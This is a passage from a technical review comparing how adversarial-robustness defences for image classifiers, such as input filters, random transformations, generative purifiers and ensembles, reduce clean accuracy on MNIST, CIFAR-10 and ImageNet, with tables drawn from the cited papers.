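The defence proposed by Xu and colleagues uses filters to detect attacks. It runs the network on both the original image and filtered copies, and rejects the image if the predictions differ too much. On MNIST, with the 1-bit and 2×2 median filters together, it caught 98.15% of successful attacks by an attacker unaware of the defence. An adaptive attack by He and colleagues evaded an earlier version. The detector also rejected 3.98% of ordinary images. If every rejection counts as an error, the defence could lower clean accuracy by up to about four points, far more than either filter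 does by itself. The rejection rate depends partly on the threshold, which Xu and colleagues set to allow false alarms on up to 5% of ordinary images.

*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) tests a simpler detector that uses only the 2×2 median filter, with a threshold chosen to maximise detection accuracy on each dataset. The detector wrongly rejected 1.73% of ordinary MNIST images and 20.27% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. The CIFAR-10 network was weak, with 78.3% clean accuracy, which probably made its predictions less stable.

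### The same filter on different networks

How much a filter lowers accuracy depends on the network behind it. Without retraining, the 1-bit filter lowered accuracy by 0.10 percentage points on Xu and colleagues' network and by 0.41 on Chen and colleagues'. In Schott and colleagues' comparison, the network with rounded pixels was 0.6 points less accurate than the undefended one. All three undefended networks had clean accuracies between 99.1% and 99.5%.

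The loss of accuracy also varies among networks trained on filtered images from the start. Panda, Chakraborty and Roy (2019), in *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network without convolutions on MNIST at several bit depths. Clean accuracy was 98.2% with 8 bits, 98.1% with 4 and 97.8% with 2. The 2-bit filter thus lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, five times the loss that remained after retraining in Chen and colleagues' test of the harsher 1-bit filter. When Panda and colleagues added adversarial training, the 2-bit network did better than the 8-bit one, with 98.5% against 98.0%. Differences between networks and training methods can evidently affect accuracy as much as the filter does.

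*Evasion Attacks* includes a recent test of a fixed filter on MNIST, but it reports clean accuracy only for the unfiltered network, so we can't calculate γ. The test applied a 16-level filter to images that PGD had already altered at ε = 0.15. The filter raised accuracy on these images from 32.47% to 46.56%, and the gain was between 14.08 and 14.60 points across five random starts.

The filter may have helped because its rounding shrank the attacker's changes. If the 16 levels are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, they are 1/15 apart. A blank pixel raised to 0.15 then rounds to 2/15, or 0.133, and an ink pixel lowered to 0.85 rounds to 13/15, or 0.867, so both changes shrink from 0.15 to 0.133. Without the filter, the network's accuracy under PGD was 75.14% at ε = 0.10 and 32.47% at ε = 0.15. A straight line between those points gives 46.7% at 0.133, almost exactly the accuracy with the filter.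 The gain may therefore depend on the choice of ε, since at ε = 0.11 the same rounding would enlarge a change to a blank pixel from 0.11 to 0.133.

### When the attacker knows about the filter

Chen and colleagues tested the 1-bit filter against an adaptive attack. To get a usable gradient, they approximated the rounding with a smooth curve. For the 1-bit filter on MNIST, their curve simplifies to

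g(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(10 − 20x))

which rises from almost 0 to almost 1 and is steepest at the 0.5 cutoff. It therefore directs the attack towards the grey pixels that can cross.

With 100 steps at ε = 0.3, this attack left the filtered network with 75.39% accuracy, compared with 0.00% for the unfiltered network under PGD. Retraining on filtered images, which also improved clean accuracy, raised the figure to 80.91%. These are upper bounds on accuracy under attack, and Schott and colleagues' wider set of attacks brought their own network with rounded pixels down to 64%. Even so, the 1-bit filter gives substantial protection on MNIST against attackers who know about it.

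Chen and colleagues attribute this success to the two well-separated clusters of pixel values in MNIST. A filter protects pixels if its levels are far apart and preserves accuracy if every pixel value is close to a level. Two levels meet both conditions on MNIST, but photographs need many levels, so an attacker can move pixels from one level to the next with small changes. On CIFAR-10, with retraining and an attack budget of 2/255, a 2-level filter gave 80.38% clean accuracy and 46.44% under attack, while a 16-level filter gave 94.22% and 13.84%.

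Fitting the levels to the data can reduce the loss of clean accuracy. When Chen and colleagues used a clustering method to choose two levels for Fashion-MNIST, clean accuracy without retraining was 82.45%, compared with 77.18% for levels at 0 and 1. On MNIST the same method made almost no difference (98.81%, compared with 98.76% for 0 and 1), because 0 and 1 already fit its pixels well.

### Adding the filter to adversarial training

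Xu and colleagues also combined the 1-bit filter with adversarial training and tested the combination on all 10,000 MNIST test images, again with an attacker unaware of the filter. Against FGSM at ε = 0.3, the filter alone gave 93.03% accuracy, compared with 92.38% for a network trained on FGSM examples. Training on PGD examples worked better than the filter at ε = 0.2 and 0.3, but slightly lowered clean accuracy.

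Combining the filter with PGD training helped most against perturbations larger than the ε = 0.3 used in training. At ε = 0.4, accuracy was 14.84% for the PGD-trained network, 87.60% for the ordinary network with the filter, and 94.21% for the PGD-trained network with the filter. This is probably because the PGD-trained network's thresholds may lie only just above 0.3, whereas the filter's cutoff is 0.5.

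Adding the filter to an adversarially trained network lowers clean accuracy only slightly. In Chen and colleagues' test, it lowered a PGD-trained network's clean accuracy from 98.40% to 98.18% and raised its accuracy under their attacks at ε = 0.3 from 92.72% to 97.32%. Retraining on filtered images raised clean accuracy to 98.49%, but accuracy under attack fell to 92.89%. The 97.32% result still needs to be tested with other attacks, since the best attack on Mądry and colleagues' leaderboard reduced a PGD-trained network's accuracy to 88.00%.

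### Filters on photographs

Xu and colleagues tested filters in the same way on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the clean-accuracy costs were much larger for median smoothing:

| Filter | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | γ (points) | ImageNet clean accuracy | γ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.84% | – | 69.70% | – |
| 5-bit | 94.55% | 0.29 | 69.40% | 0.30 |
| 4-bit | 93.11% | 1.73 | 68.00% | 1.70 |
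| 2×2 median | 89.29% | 5.55 | 65.40% | 4.30 |
| 3×3 median | – | – | 62.10% | 7.60 |

The 2×2 median filter lowered accuracy by 0.15 percentage points on MNIST and 5.55 on CIFAR-10, 37 times as much. In the follow-up note, the filter lowered the weaker CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by a similar amount, from 78.3% to 73.0% on the first 1,000 test images. On the first 1,000 MNIST images, it lowered accuracy from 99.5% to 99.4%, a difference of one image.

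Median smoothing was also the most effective of these filters on photographs when the attacker did not know about it. On CIFAR-10, the 2×2 version raised mean accuracy under attack from 2.27% to 77.27%, compared with 44.82% for the 4-bit filter, but it also reduced clean accuracy more. On MNIST, by contrast, the 1-bit filter reduced clean accuracy the least and gave the highest mean accuracy under attack.

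More elaborate transformations can lower clean accuracy substantially, even after retraining. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tested several on ImageNet with a network that had about 76% clean accuracy. Total variation minimisation keeps a random half of the pixels and builds the smoothest image that roughly agrees with them. Quilting rebuilds the image from patches of 5 by 5 pixels, chosen from a million taken from unaltered photographs. Some versions of quilting also choose at random among similar patches, so neither method is a purely fixed filter.

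Guo and colleagues found that quilting severely reduced clean accuracy when the network had trained only on ordinary images. After training on transformed images, clean accuracy was 69.66% with quilting and 66.29% with total variation minimisation, still losses of about 6 and 10 points. Unfamiliar images can't explain much of the remaining loss, which suggests that both methods remove detail the network needs. Averaging the predictions from the two methods gave 72.38%, a loss of about 4 points.

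Recent figures for JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to make files smaller, are harder to interpret. In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) applied filters to 500 small photographs without retraining the network. Clean accuracy fell by 9.0 points with JPEG at quality 90 and by 19.6 points at quality 50. They had selected only images that the network already labelled correctly, so the filters could add errors but not correct any. Their 4-bit filter lowered clean accuracy by 43.0 points, compared with 1.70 in Xu and colleagues' ImageNet test. Mukta and colleagues also report that the network's internal scaling of its inputs distorted their measurements of image quality. This scaling may also have affected the accuracies.

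## How much accuracy do random and generative transformations cost?

Random transformations change an image differently each time, and generative transformations replace it with a neural network's reconstruction. On MNIST, these defences reduce clean accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 30 percentage points, depending mostly on how strongly they alter the image and how much computing time they use.

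### Random transformation with voting

If a classifier sees only one random copy of an image, its answer depends partly on luck. It might label most copies of a digit correctly but happen to receive a bad one. Voting reduces this risk in three steps:

1. Make N copies of the image, each transformed at random.
2. Classify every copy.
3. Return the most common label.

Some defences average the classifier's scores over the copies instead of counting labels. *Stochastic Security* (2020) writes this as F(x) = E[f(T(x))], where T(x) is a random copy of x and f gives the classifier's scores. Each copy is random, but the exact average is fixed, and a larger N gives a closer estimate of it.

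To see what voting can repair, suppose the classifier labels a share q of an image's copies correctly and gives all the others the same wrong label. The chance that the majority is right is then:

| Share of copies labelled correctly, q | 1 copy | 3 copies | 11 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 25% |

With one transformed copy per image, clean accuracy is the average over the test images of q, the probability that a copy is classified correctly. Voting over more copies helps with digits that are usually classified correctly, because it corrects occasional bad draws, but it hurts accuracy on digits that the transformation usually makes look like another one.

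In *Enhancing Transformation-Based Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks with a Distribution Classifier*, Kou, Lee and colleagues (2019) found that clean accuracy on MNIST under voting rose and then levelled off as they increased the number of copies, while accuracy on attacked images hardly changed.

### What voting costs on MNIST

Kou and colleagues used 100 copies per image, which makes classification about 100 times slower. They tested three transformations on a small convolutional network with 98.7% clean accuracy:

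- Random pixel noise changes each pixel by a random amount.
- Pixel deflection repeatedly replaces a random pixel with another from the area around it.
- Random resizing shrinks the image to a random size and fills the space around it with blank pixels.

They also trained a second, much smaller classifier to replace the vote. For each digit, it receives the distribution of probabilities that the network gave that digit across the 100 copies. They trained it on the distributions from 1,000 unaltered training images and used no attacked images.

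This distribution classifier can correct some errors that voting can't. After 300 pixel deflections, the network labels most copies of some 6s as 5s, so the vote is wrong. But the spread of probabilities still differs from that of a real 5, and the distribution classifier can learn the difference.

The table averages the results over the three transformations. The attacker did not know about the defence.

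| Attack | Clean, voting | Clean, distribution classifier | Attacked, voting | Attacked, distribution classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 91.5% | 97.6% | 23.5% | 31.4% |
| FGSM in repeated small steps | 98.3% | 98.5% | 66.8% | 80.2% |
| DeepFool | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 97.6% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 99.3% | 99.4% | 96.3% | 98.3% |

DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack search for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, so a mild transformation often undoes them.

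The clean percentages include only images that the network labelled correctly without a transformation, so the undefended baseline is 100% instead of 98.7%. The attacked percentages include only images on which the attack had succeeded, so the undefended baseline is 0%. The attacked percentages are therefore recovery rates and can't be read as robust accuracy.

Clean accuracy differs between rows because Kou and colleagues tuned the transformations separately for each attack. They chose the settings that recovered the largest number of attacked images, regardless of clean accuracy. Against FGSM, which used a large budget of 0.39, the chosen settings were severe. Pixel deflection made 300 replacements in an image of 784 pixels, and random resizing could shrink a digit to 4 by 4 pixels. In practice, a defender has to choose a setting without knowing the attack, and a setting strong enough for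 FGSM substantially reduces clean accuracy.

Voting did worst with pixel deflection tuned for FGSM, where clean accuracy was 87.6%. On the whole test set, this corresponds to a γ of 10.9 to 12.2 points, depending on how many of the network's original errors the vote corrects. The distribution classifier raised that clean accuracy from 87.6% to 96.9%. Averaged over all transformations and attacks, it improved clean accuracy by 1.7 points and recovery by 5.9 points, but nearly all of the clean improvement came from the FGSM settings.

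### Why training for randomness weakens the defence

A defender can also recover clean accuracy by training the network itself on randomly transformed images. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that this removes much of the protection. If a classifier gives the same answer whatever the random transformation does, an attacker can ignore the transformation.

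They prove this in a simple case. An input is a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The undefended classifier predicts the class from the sign of x, and an attacker can shift x by up to ε. The classifier's clean accuracy is Φ(1) and its robust accuracy is Φ(1 − ε), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

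The defence adds a random amount with mean 1 and standard deviation σ to each input x. The classifier's cutoff initially stays at 0, although the inputs have moved up by 1 on average. Training on the transformed inputs moves the cutoff to 1. Voting over many draws then cancels the remaining randomness, so the classifier again classifies by the sign of x.

With ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, Gao and colleagues' formulas give:

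| Classifier | Clean accuracy, p_d | Correct answers that survive, 1 − α | Robust accuracy, r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, after retraining | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, with voting over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by 1 − α, which rises when the defence is added and falls again as clean accuracy recovers. But the random shift lowers robust accuracy as a share of all inputs. It pushes half of the lower class over the cutoff before any attack, and α excludes those errors. It also moves the upper class further from the cutoff, so attacks change a smaller share of the remaining correct answers. In this example, the defence looks useful only if the evaluator ignores the inputs misclassified before any attack.

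The theorem covers a one-dimensional task, but experiments on photographs showed a similar pattern. Gao and colleagues tested two defences on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, taking a majority vote over 500 predictions. The first, BaRT, applied up to six randomly chosen transformations in a row. Fine-tuning the network on the transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but it also raised the attack success rate to nearly 100%. The second defence added random noise. At the higher noise levels, a targeted attack almost never succeeded before fine-tuning but succeeded much more often afterwards.

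Many random defences gave little protection in the first place. Researchers had broken five of them by averaging the gradient over random draws. Gao and colleagues repeated the attacks without averaging, using more or smaller steps in some cases, and still succeeded 96.1% to 100% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adding randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason for it.

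Gao and colleagues did not test on MNIST, where a heavy transformation may also destroy information, so voting need not restore the original classifier exactly. Their argument is still relevant to Kou and colleagues' results, because the distribution classifier learns to recover the correct label despite the randomness, which may help an attacker who knows about the defence. Kou and colleagues tested the complete defence against an attack that uses only its final labels. The attack needed larger changes to fool voting than to fool the undefended network, and the largest to fool the distribution classifier. They left gradient attacks on the complete defence to future work. Gao and colleagues accept that randomness makes attacks harder for someone who knows little about the transformation and can submit only a few images.

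### Searching for a reconstruction

In a generative defence, the classifier never receives the original image. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator, G, turns a short list of random numbers, z, into an image, and the other network is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. After training on unaltered digits, the generator produces images that resemble them.

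Given an image x, Defense-GAN does the following:

1. Choose R random lists z as starting points.
2. Improve each one with L gradient steps that reduce ‖G(z) − x‖², the squared distance between the generated image and x.
3. Keep the generated image closest to x.
4. Classify that image.

If the generator can produce only ordinary digits, the reconstruction should leave out the attacker's changes. Ideally, the generator would also reproduce every unaltered digit almost exactly, so clean accuracy would not fall.

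In practice, the search has to be long enough. Samangouei and colleagues varied the search length L with R fixed at 10. They trained one classifier on original images and another on reconstructions, and used an FGSM attack at ε = 0.3 computed on a different network.

| Steps, L | Clean, trained on originals | Clean, trained on reconstructions | Attacked, trained on reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
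| 25 | 91.41% | 92.73% | 79.55% |
| 50 | 93.71% | 95.67% | 85.16% |
| 100 | 95.60% | 97.28% | 89.53% |
| 200 | 97.12% | 98.60% | 92.10% |
| 400 | 98.08% | 98.69% | 93.32% |
| 800 | 99.38% | 99.34% | 93.19% |
| 1,600 | 99.67% | 99.63% | 90.81% |

Their tables do not include this classifier's accuracy without the defence, so γ is only approximate. At 1,600 steps it must be close to zero, because 99.67% is only 0.10 points below the best result on LeCun and colleagues' list. At 25 steps it is probably about 8 points.

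Clean accuracy keeps improving with more search steps, but accuracy under attack peaks at around 400. A longer search finds an image so close to x that it also reproduces some of the attacker's changes. For the classifier trained on reconstructions, stopping at 400 steps instead of 1,600 lowers clean accuracy by 0.94 points and raises accuracy under attack by 2.51 points.

The number of restarts matters even more. These results are for L = 100:

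| Restarts, R | Clean, trained on originals | Clean, trained on reconstructions | Attacked, trained on reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.36% | 70.35% | 53.29% |
| 2 | 80.80% | 86.19% | 67.22% |
| 5 | 92.13% | 95.23% | 81.99% |
| 10 | 95.60% | 98.10% | 89.56% |
| 20 | 97.53% | 99.66% | 94.56% |

The classifier trained on reconstructions has a clean accuracy of 97.28% at L = 100 and R = 10 in the first table and 98.10% in the second. Samangouei and colleagues report a spread of 1.64 points for the 97.28% result, so small differences between neighbouring rows may not be real.

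Adding restarts also regains accuracy in less computing time than adding gradient steps. Each gradient step depends on the previous one, so computing time grows roughly in proportion to L, but separate restarts can run in parallel. At the largest L that Samangouei and colleagues timed, going from one restart to 20 increased the time from 0.54 to 0.83 seconds.

### When the reconstruction shows another digit

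Restarts help because gradient steps only move towards better images near the starting point, and the best of those may show the wrong digit. If the input is a 4 and the search ends at a 9, the classifier receives a picture of a 9, so even a perfect classifier would give the wrong answer. *Defense-VAE* (2018) reports that Defense-GAN often failed to recover the right class from attacked Fashion-MNIST images, even with 10 restarts and 200 steps. More searching can't help if the generator never learned to draw an unusual style of digit.

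Another part of the loss arises, as with fixed filters, because the classifier has not seen transformed images before. Training on reconstructions reduces this part. With one restart, it raised clean accuracy by 6 points, but only to 70.35%, so most of the errors probably came from reconstructions that no longer showed the right digit. With 20 restarts, it raised clean accuracy from 97.53% to 99.66%, removing nearly all of the loss. By 800 steps in the first table, it made no difference because the reconstructions were already close to the originals.

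On Fashion-MNIST, the classifier trained on reconstructions reached 96.40% clean accuracy after 1,600 steps, whereas the best of the paper's four undefended classifiers reached 93.46%. This gain warrants some caution. A reconstruction contains no information about the garment that wasn't already in the image, so it is hard to see why reconstruction would help this much.

### Reconstructing in one pass

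An autoencoder, a network trained to copy its input to its output, avoids the search. If it is trained only on unaltered digits, it tends to copy ordinary features better than an attacker's changes.

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, used autoencoders in two ways. Detectors reject an image if the autoencoder reconstructs it poorly, and a "reformer" passes the remaining images through an autoencoder before classification. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell from 99.4% to 99.1%, so γ was 0.3 points. They report a test set of 1,000 images, which would make the difference three images. Each of the two detectors could reject at most 0.1% of the unaltered images used to set its threshold, so rejections probably account for no more than 0.2 points of the loss. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell 3.8 points, from 90.6% to 86.8%.

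*PuVAE* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2019) uses a variational autoencoder, which encodes an image as a random point near a learned average. This version also takes a label as input, so it can reconstruct the image once as each of the ten digits. The classifier then receives the reconstruction closest to the original. This took 0.11 seconds for 128 images, compared with 14.8 seconds for Defense-GAN at 200 steps and 20 restarts.

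PuVAE can fail on an unattacked image if the wrong digit gives the closest reconstruction. Its training settings may increase this risk. Hwang and colleagues chose the settings that worked best on attacked images, and these made the network generate a typical example of each digit instead of copying the input closely. An unusual 4 could then be closer to a typical 9 than to a typical 4.

How often this happens is unknown, because Hwang and colleagues did not report clean accuracy after purification. The 99.51% and 99.29% they list under "No Attack" are the accuracies of the two classifiers without PuVAE. With PuVAE, the highest accuracies under attack were 92.33% and 92.92%. Accuracy on purified clean images should be at least about as high, so γ is probably between zero and 7 points.

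The "Clean" column in Santhanam and Grnarova's *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN* (2018) can cause similar confusion. It gives accuracy on attacked images after the defence has cleaned them, and does not measure how cleaning affects unaltered images.

### Attackers who know about the reconstruction

MagNet lowers clean accuracy only slightly, but its robustness was much lower under a stronger attack than in its original tests. Meng and Chen reported more than 99% accuracy under nine of ten attacks on MNIST, but they counted an attacked image as correct if MagNet refused to classify it, and the attacker did not know about the defence. Their FGSM budgets were only 0.005 and 0.010, at most a thirtieth of the usual 0.3. Under FGSM at 0.3, Hwang and colleagues measured accuracies of 26.90% and 71.70% for MagNet's reformer with their two classifiers.

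Meng and Chen also found that an attacker who knew the reformer could fool it every time, so they trained eight autoencoders and chose one at random for each use. On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy under attack from 0% to about 80%, with a clean accuracy of 89.0%. The random choice itself did not lower clean accuracy, since the eight autoencoders individually gave between 88.7% and 89.3%. But the attack targeted only one autoencoder at a time, and an attacker could look for changes that fool all eight. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) finds that MagNet is also less effective against attacks that keep the sum of all pixel changes small, even when the attacker is unaware of MagNet.

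Defense-GAN seemed much stronger against informed attackers. With 200 search steps and 10 restarts, Samangouei and colleagues' most accurate classifier kept 98.8% accuracy under white-box FGSM at ε = 0.3, but only 93.1% and 91.4% when they computed FGSM on other networks without access to the defence. An attacker with full access can also use those weaker attacks, so white-box accuracy should not be higher. Samangouei and colleagues attribute the defence's strength partly to the difficulty of computing gradients through hundreds of search steps, which is probably why the white-box attack failed. Later adaptive attacks found many more adversarial examples, showing that Defense-GAN's robust accuracy is well below the original white-box figures.

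Defense-GAN also did badly in Santhanam and Grnarova's tests on MNIST. Its accuracy was 74% under PGD but only 12% under repeated FGSM steps, compared with 97% for the undefended classifier on unaltered images. They trained their generator for just 2,000 steps without tuning it, which may partly explain the poor result. The gap between the two attacks is odd, since they are very similar, and may reflect different settings.

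### Diffusion models

Recent purifiers mostly use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. The purifier adds random noise to the input and then removes it step by step. The noise covers the attacker's changes, but it also covers details of the image, which the model then has to estimate.

*Divide and Conquer* (2025) reports how the noise level affected an earlier purifier's accuracy on photographs. Raising the level from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered clean accuracy from 73.96% to 72.85% but increased accuracy under attack from 40.63% to 48.24%. Raising it further to 0.4 lowered both, to 61.71% and 41.67%, because the purified image no longer reliably showed the same object as the original.

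*PurSAMERE* (2026) shows a steeper trade-off on CIFAR-10 with a different kind of purifier. Strengthening the purification lowered clean accuracy from 91.18% to 85.68% and raised accuracy under attack from 48.17% to 69.08%.

Current papers usually measure clean accuracy with the defence in place. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) defines standard accuracy as accuracy on unaltered images after purification. But recent work concentrates on harder datasets. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), for example, covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, photographed house numbers and ImageNet. On MNIST, *DiffDefense* (2023) reports that reconstruction with a diffusion model raised accuracy under PGD from 5.81% to 95.94%, but these figures do not show how many unaltered digits are misclassified because of the reconstruction.

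Random and generative transformations may noticeably lower clean accuracy, even on MNIST. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that blurring and JPEG compression barely changed clean images, while diffusion purifiers markedly changed their structure. These changes also make diffusion purifiers harder to test, because the common adaptive attack that treats a transformation as if it left the image unchanged works poorly against them.

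## What do ensembles do to clean accuracy?

On MNIST, combining the outputs of several networks usually raises clean accuracy by about 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, which makes ensembles the main exception to the pattern of defences lowering clean accuracy. The gain can disappear if training pushes the networks to differ from one another, if many members are weak, or if the ensemble outputs a prediction only when its members agree.

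The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Comparing an ensemble with one undefended network measures the clean-accuracy cost (γ) of the whole defence. Comparing it with an ordinary ensemble of the same size measures only the effect of the special training or combining rule, which can lower clean accuracy even when the whole defence is more accurate than a single network.

### A vote among three

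Suppose three networks each mislabel 100 of the 10,000 test images, and the majority decides. If a three-way split counts as an error, the vote fails on every image that at least two networks get wrong. The number of such images depends on how far the errors overlap:

| Overlap of the errors | Images that two or more networks get wrong | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| No image fools two networks | 0 | 100% |
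| Errors are independent | about 3 | 99.97% |
| All three make the same errors | 100 | 99% |
| Each misread image fools exactly two | 150 | 98.5% |

In the last case the vote is worse than any of its members. This is unlikely in practice, but the errors of real networks are also far from independent. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports three networks that made 44, 39 and 43 errors on MNIST. If those errors had been independent, a majority vote would have misread less than one image on average. Averaging the three networks' outputs left 32 errors, probably because most of the misread digits are hard for any network.

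A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best member when the members are unequal, because two weak networks can outvote a strong one. If one network is right 99% of the time and two others are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, the majority is right only 95.7% of the time.

### Averaging ordinary networks

Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2018), in *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*, tested ensembles of ten small convolutional networks. They averaged the networks' probabilities and chose the label with the highest average. Four designs made the networks differ:

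- Random starts: the networks have the same structure but begin training from different random weights.
- Mixed structures: some networks also have extra filters or an extra layer.
- Bagging: each network trains on 60,000 images drawn at random with replacement, which on average include 63.2% of the original training images.
- Noise: each network trains on images with a little random noise added.

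A single network with ordinary training had 99.12% clean accuracy. The table shows how much each ensemble improved on that figure, along with accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3 and under eight smaller steps with a total budget of 0.2. Strauss and colleagues computed each attack in two ways, and the table shows the lower of the two accuracies.

| Design | Clean accuracy | Gain over one ordinary network (points) | FGSM | Eight steps |
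|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 99.42% | 0.30 | 45.17% | 65.18% |
| Mixed structures | 99.42% | 0.30 | 46.09% | 66.56% |
| Bagging | 99.27% | 0.15 | 57.16% | 70.68% |
| Noise | 99.20% | 0.08 | 70.43% | 91.52% |

All four designs have a negative γ, but the ones that did better under attack gained less clean accuracy. Bagging gives each network fewer distinct images to learn from, and noise makes the training images less like the test images. Noise has a much larger effect on the photographs in CIFAR-10, where it led to a loss of about 3 points instead of the small gain seen on MNIST. One ordinary network reached 79.84% on CIFAR-10, the ensemble with random starts 84.48%, and the ensemble trained with noise 76.87%.

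The accuracies under attack are probably too high. The random-start ensemble kept 88.75% accuracy after eight steps along the average gradient of all ten networks, but only 65.18% after eight steps along the gradient of a single network. An attacker who knows all ten networks can choose to attack just one, so the averaged attack was evidently working badly. Strauss and colleagues suggest that the gradients of different networks pointed in conflicting directions.

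Averaging can also offset the clean accuracy lost to another defence. A single network trained on FGSM examples had 99.02% clean accuracy, 0.10 points below the ordinary network. A bagged ensemble of such networks had 99.27%, the same as bagging alone, and its accuracy under FGSM rose from 57.16% to 87.03%. Bagging recovered only part of the accuracy lost to defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened probabilities. A single distilled network had 98.40% clean accuracy, and a bagged ensemble of distilled networks had 98.75%.

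### Training networks to differ

Networks trained separately on the same images often share weaknesses, so a change that fools one tends to fool the others. Several defences therefore train the ensemble's members together and penalise similarity between them. The penalty's effect on clean accuracy depends on which aspect of the members it forces to differ.

Pang and colleagues leave the correct label alone and make the networks differ only in the probabilities they give to wrong labels. For each training image they take the nine probabilities that a network gives to the wrong digits and scale them to a vector of length 1. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix M, the diversity of the ensemble is

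D = det(MᵀM)

D is 0 if two networks spread their doubt in the same proportions, and 1 if the vectors are all at right angles. Training then rewards the quantity

a · H + b · log D

where H is the entropy of the averaged output, which is larger when the ensemble is less certain, and a and b are weights. The entropy term is necessary because training otherwise pushes the probability of the correct digit towards 1 and leaves no doubt to spread around.

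Pang and colleagues derive the ideal output under this reward. With K networks and L labels, the probability F that each network should give the correct label satisfies

1/F = (a/K) · log[F(L − 1)/(1 − F)]

The MNIST ensemble had K = 3, L = 10 and a = 2, which gives F ≈ 0.59. Ideally, each network would divide the remaining 0.41 of probability equally among three wrong digits, about 0.14 each, with no wrong digit shared between networks. Every network would still give the correct digit a much higher probability than any other, so in principle the penalty need not reduce clean accuracy.

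The measured error rates broadly agree with this:

| Classifier | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, diversity | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.44% | 0.36% | 8.30% | 9.34% |
| Network 2 | 0.39% | 0.47% | 8.52% | 9.34% |
| Network 3 | 0.43% | 0.47% | 8.67% | 9.92% |
| Ensemble | 0.32% | 0.28% | 6.78% | 6.56% |

On MNIST, two of the three networks got worse and one improved, while the ensemble's error fell from 0.32% to 0.28%. That difference is four images and would mean little alone. But on CIFAR-10 the ensemble also improved although all three networks got worse, and on CIFAR-100 the ensemble's error fell from 30.35% to 29.80% although each network's error rose by 3 to 5 points. The ensembles evidently improved because their networks shared fewer errors, even though most of the networks made more.

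Diversity training also raised accuracy from 6.3% to 41.0% under ten steps of PGD at ε = 0.15, half the usual budget. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues later weakened this defence and twelve others with adaptive attacks.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, make the networks differ in their gradients instead. If two networks' gradients point the same way, one change to the image raises the loss of both. They measure the alignment of each pair by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The penalty for an ensemble is

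log Σ exp(cos θₐ_b)

summed over all pairs of networks a and b. The most closely aligned pairs contribute most to it.

On MNIST, an ordinary ensemble of five networks had 99.4% clean accuracy, and the diverse ensemble, trained with a penalty for similar gradients, had 99.2%, a loss of 0.2 points. On CIFAR-10, the losses were 1.5, 2.7 and 4.9 points in three tests with different networks. Kariyappa and Qureshi expect this, and note that a heavier penalty increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. One likely reason is that networks which recognise a digit from the same strokes naturally have similar gradients, so the penalty pushes some of them towards less useful features. But the diverse ensembles also trained on extra noisy images, which may account for part of the loss.

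The attacker in these tests could not see the ensemble's weights and computed each attack on a separately trained copy. The most damaging attack at ε = 0.3 left the ordinary ensemble with 0.7% accuracy and the diverse one with 16.9%. An attacker with full access could reduce accuracy at least as much.

### Ensemble adversarial training

Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues proposed in 2017, normally produces one network despite its name. The method first trains several ordinary networks and computes adversarial examples against them, then trains a new network on both those examples and unaltered images. Only the new network is used for classification, so any effect on clean accuracy comes from adversarial training and not from averaging the predictions of several networks.

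Kariyappa and Qureshi combined the two ideas by applying a version of this training to all five members of an ensemble, with examples from one previously trained model. Clean accuracy on MNIST was 99.4% with or without this training, and 99.3% when they added the gradient penalty. That drop of 0.1 points is half the drop from the gradient penalty alone, though a difference of 0.1 may be accidental at this level of rounding. On CIFAR-10, the training alone lowered clean accuracy by 1.0 to 2.3 points. Under the most damaging attack at ε = 0.3 on MNIST, the ensemble's accuracy was 42.5% with the training alone and 61.4% with both methods.

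### The combining rule

The same networks can give different answers under different rules. Suppose three networks see a badly written 4:

| Network | Probability of 4 | Probability of 9 | All other digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

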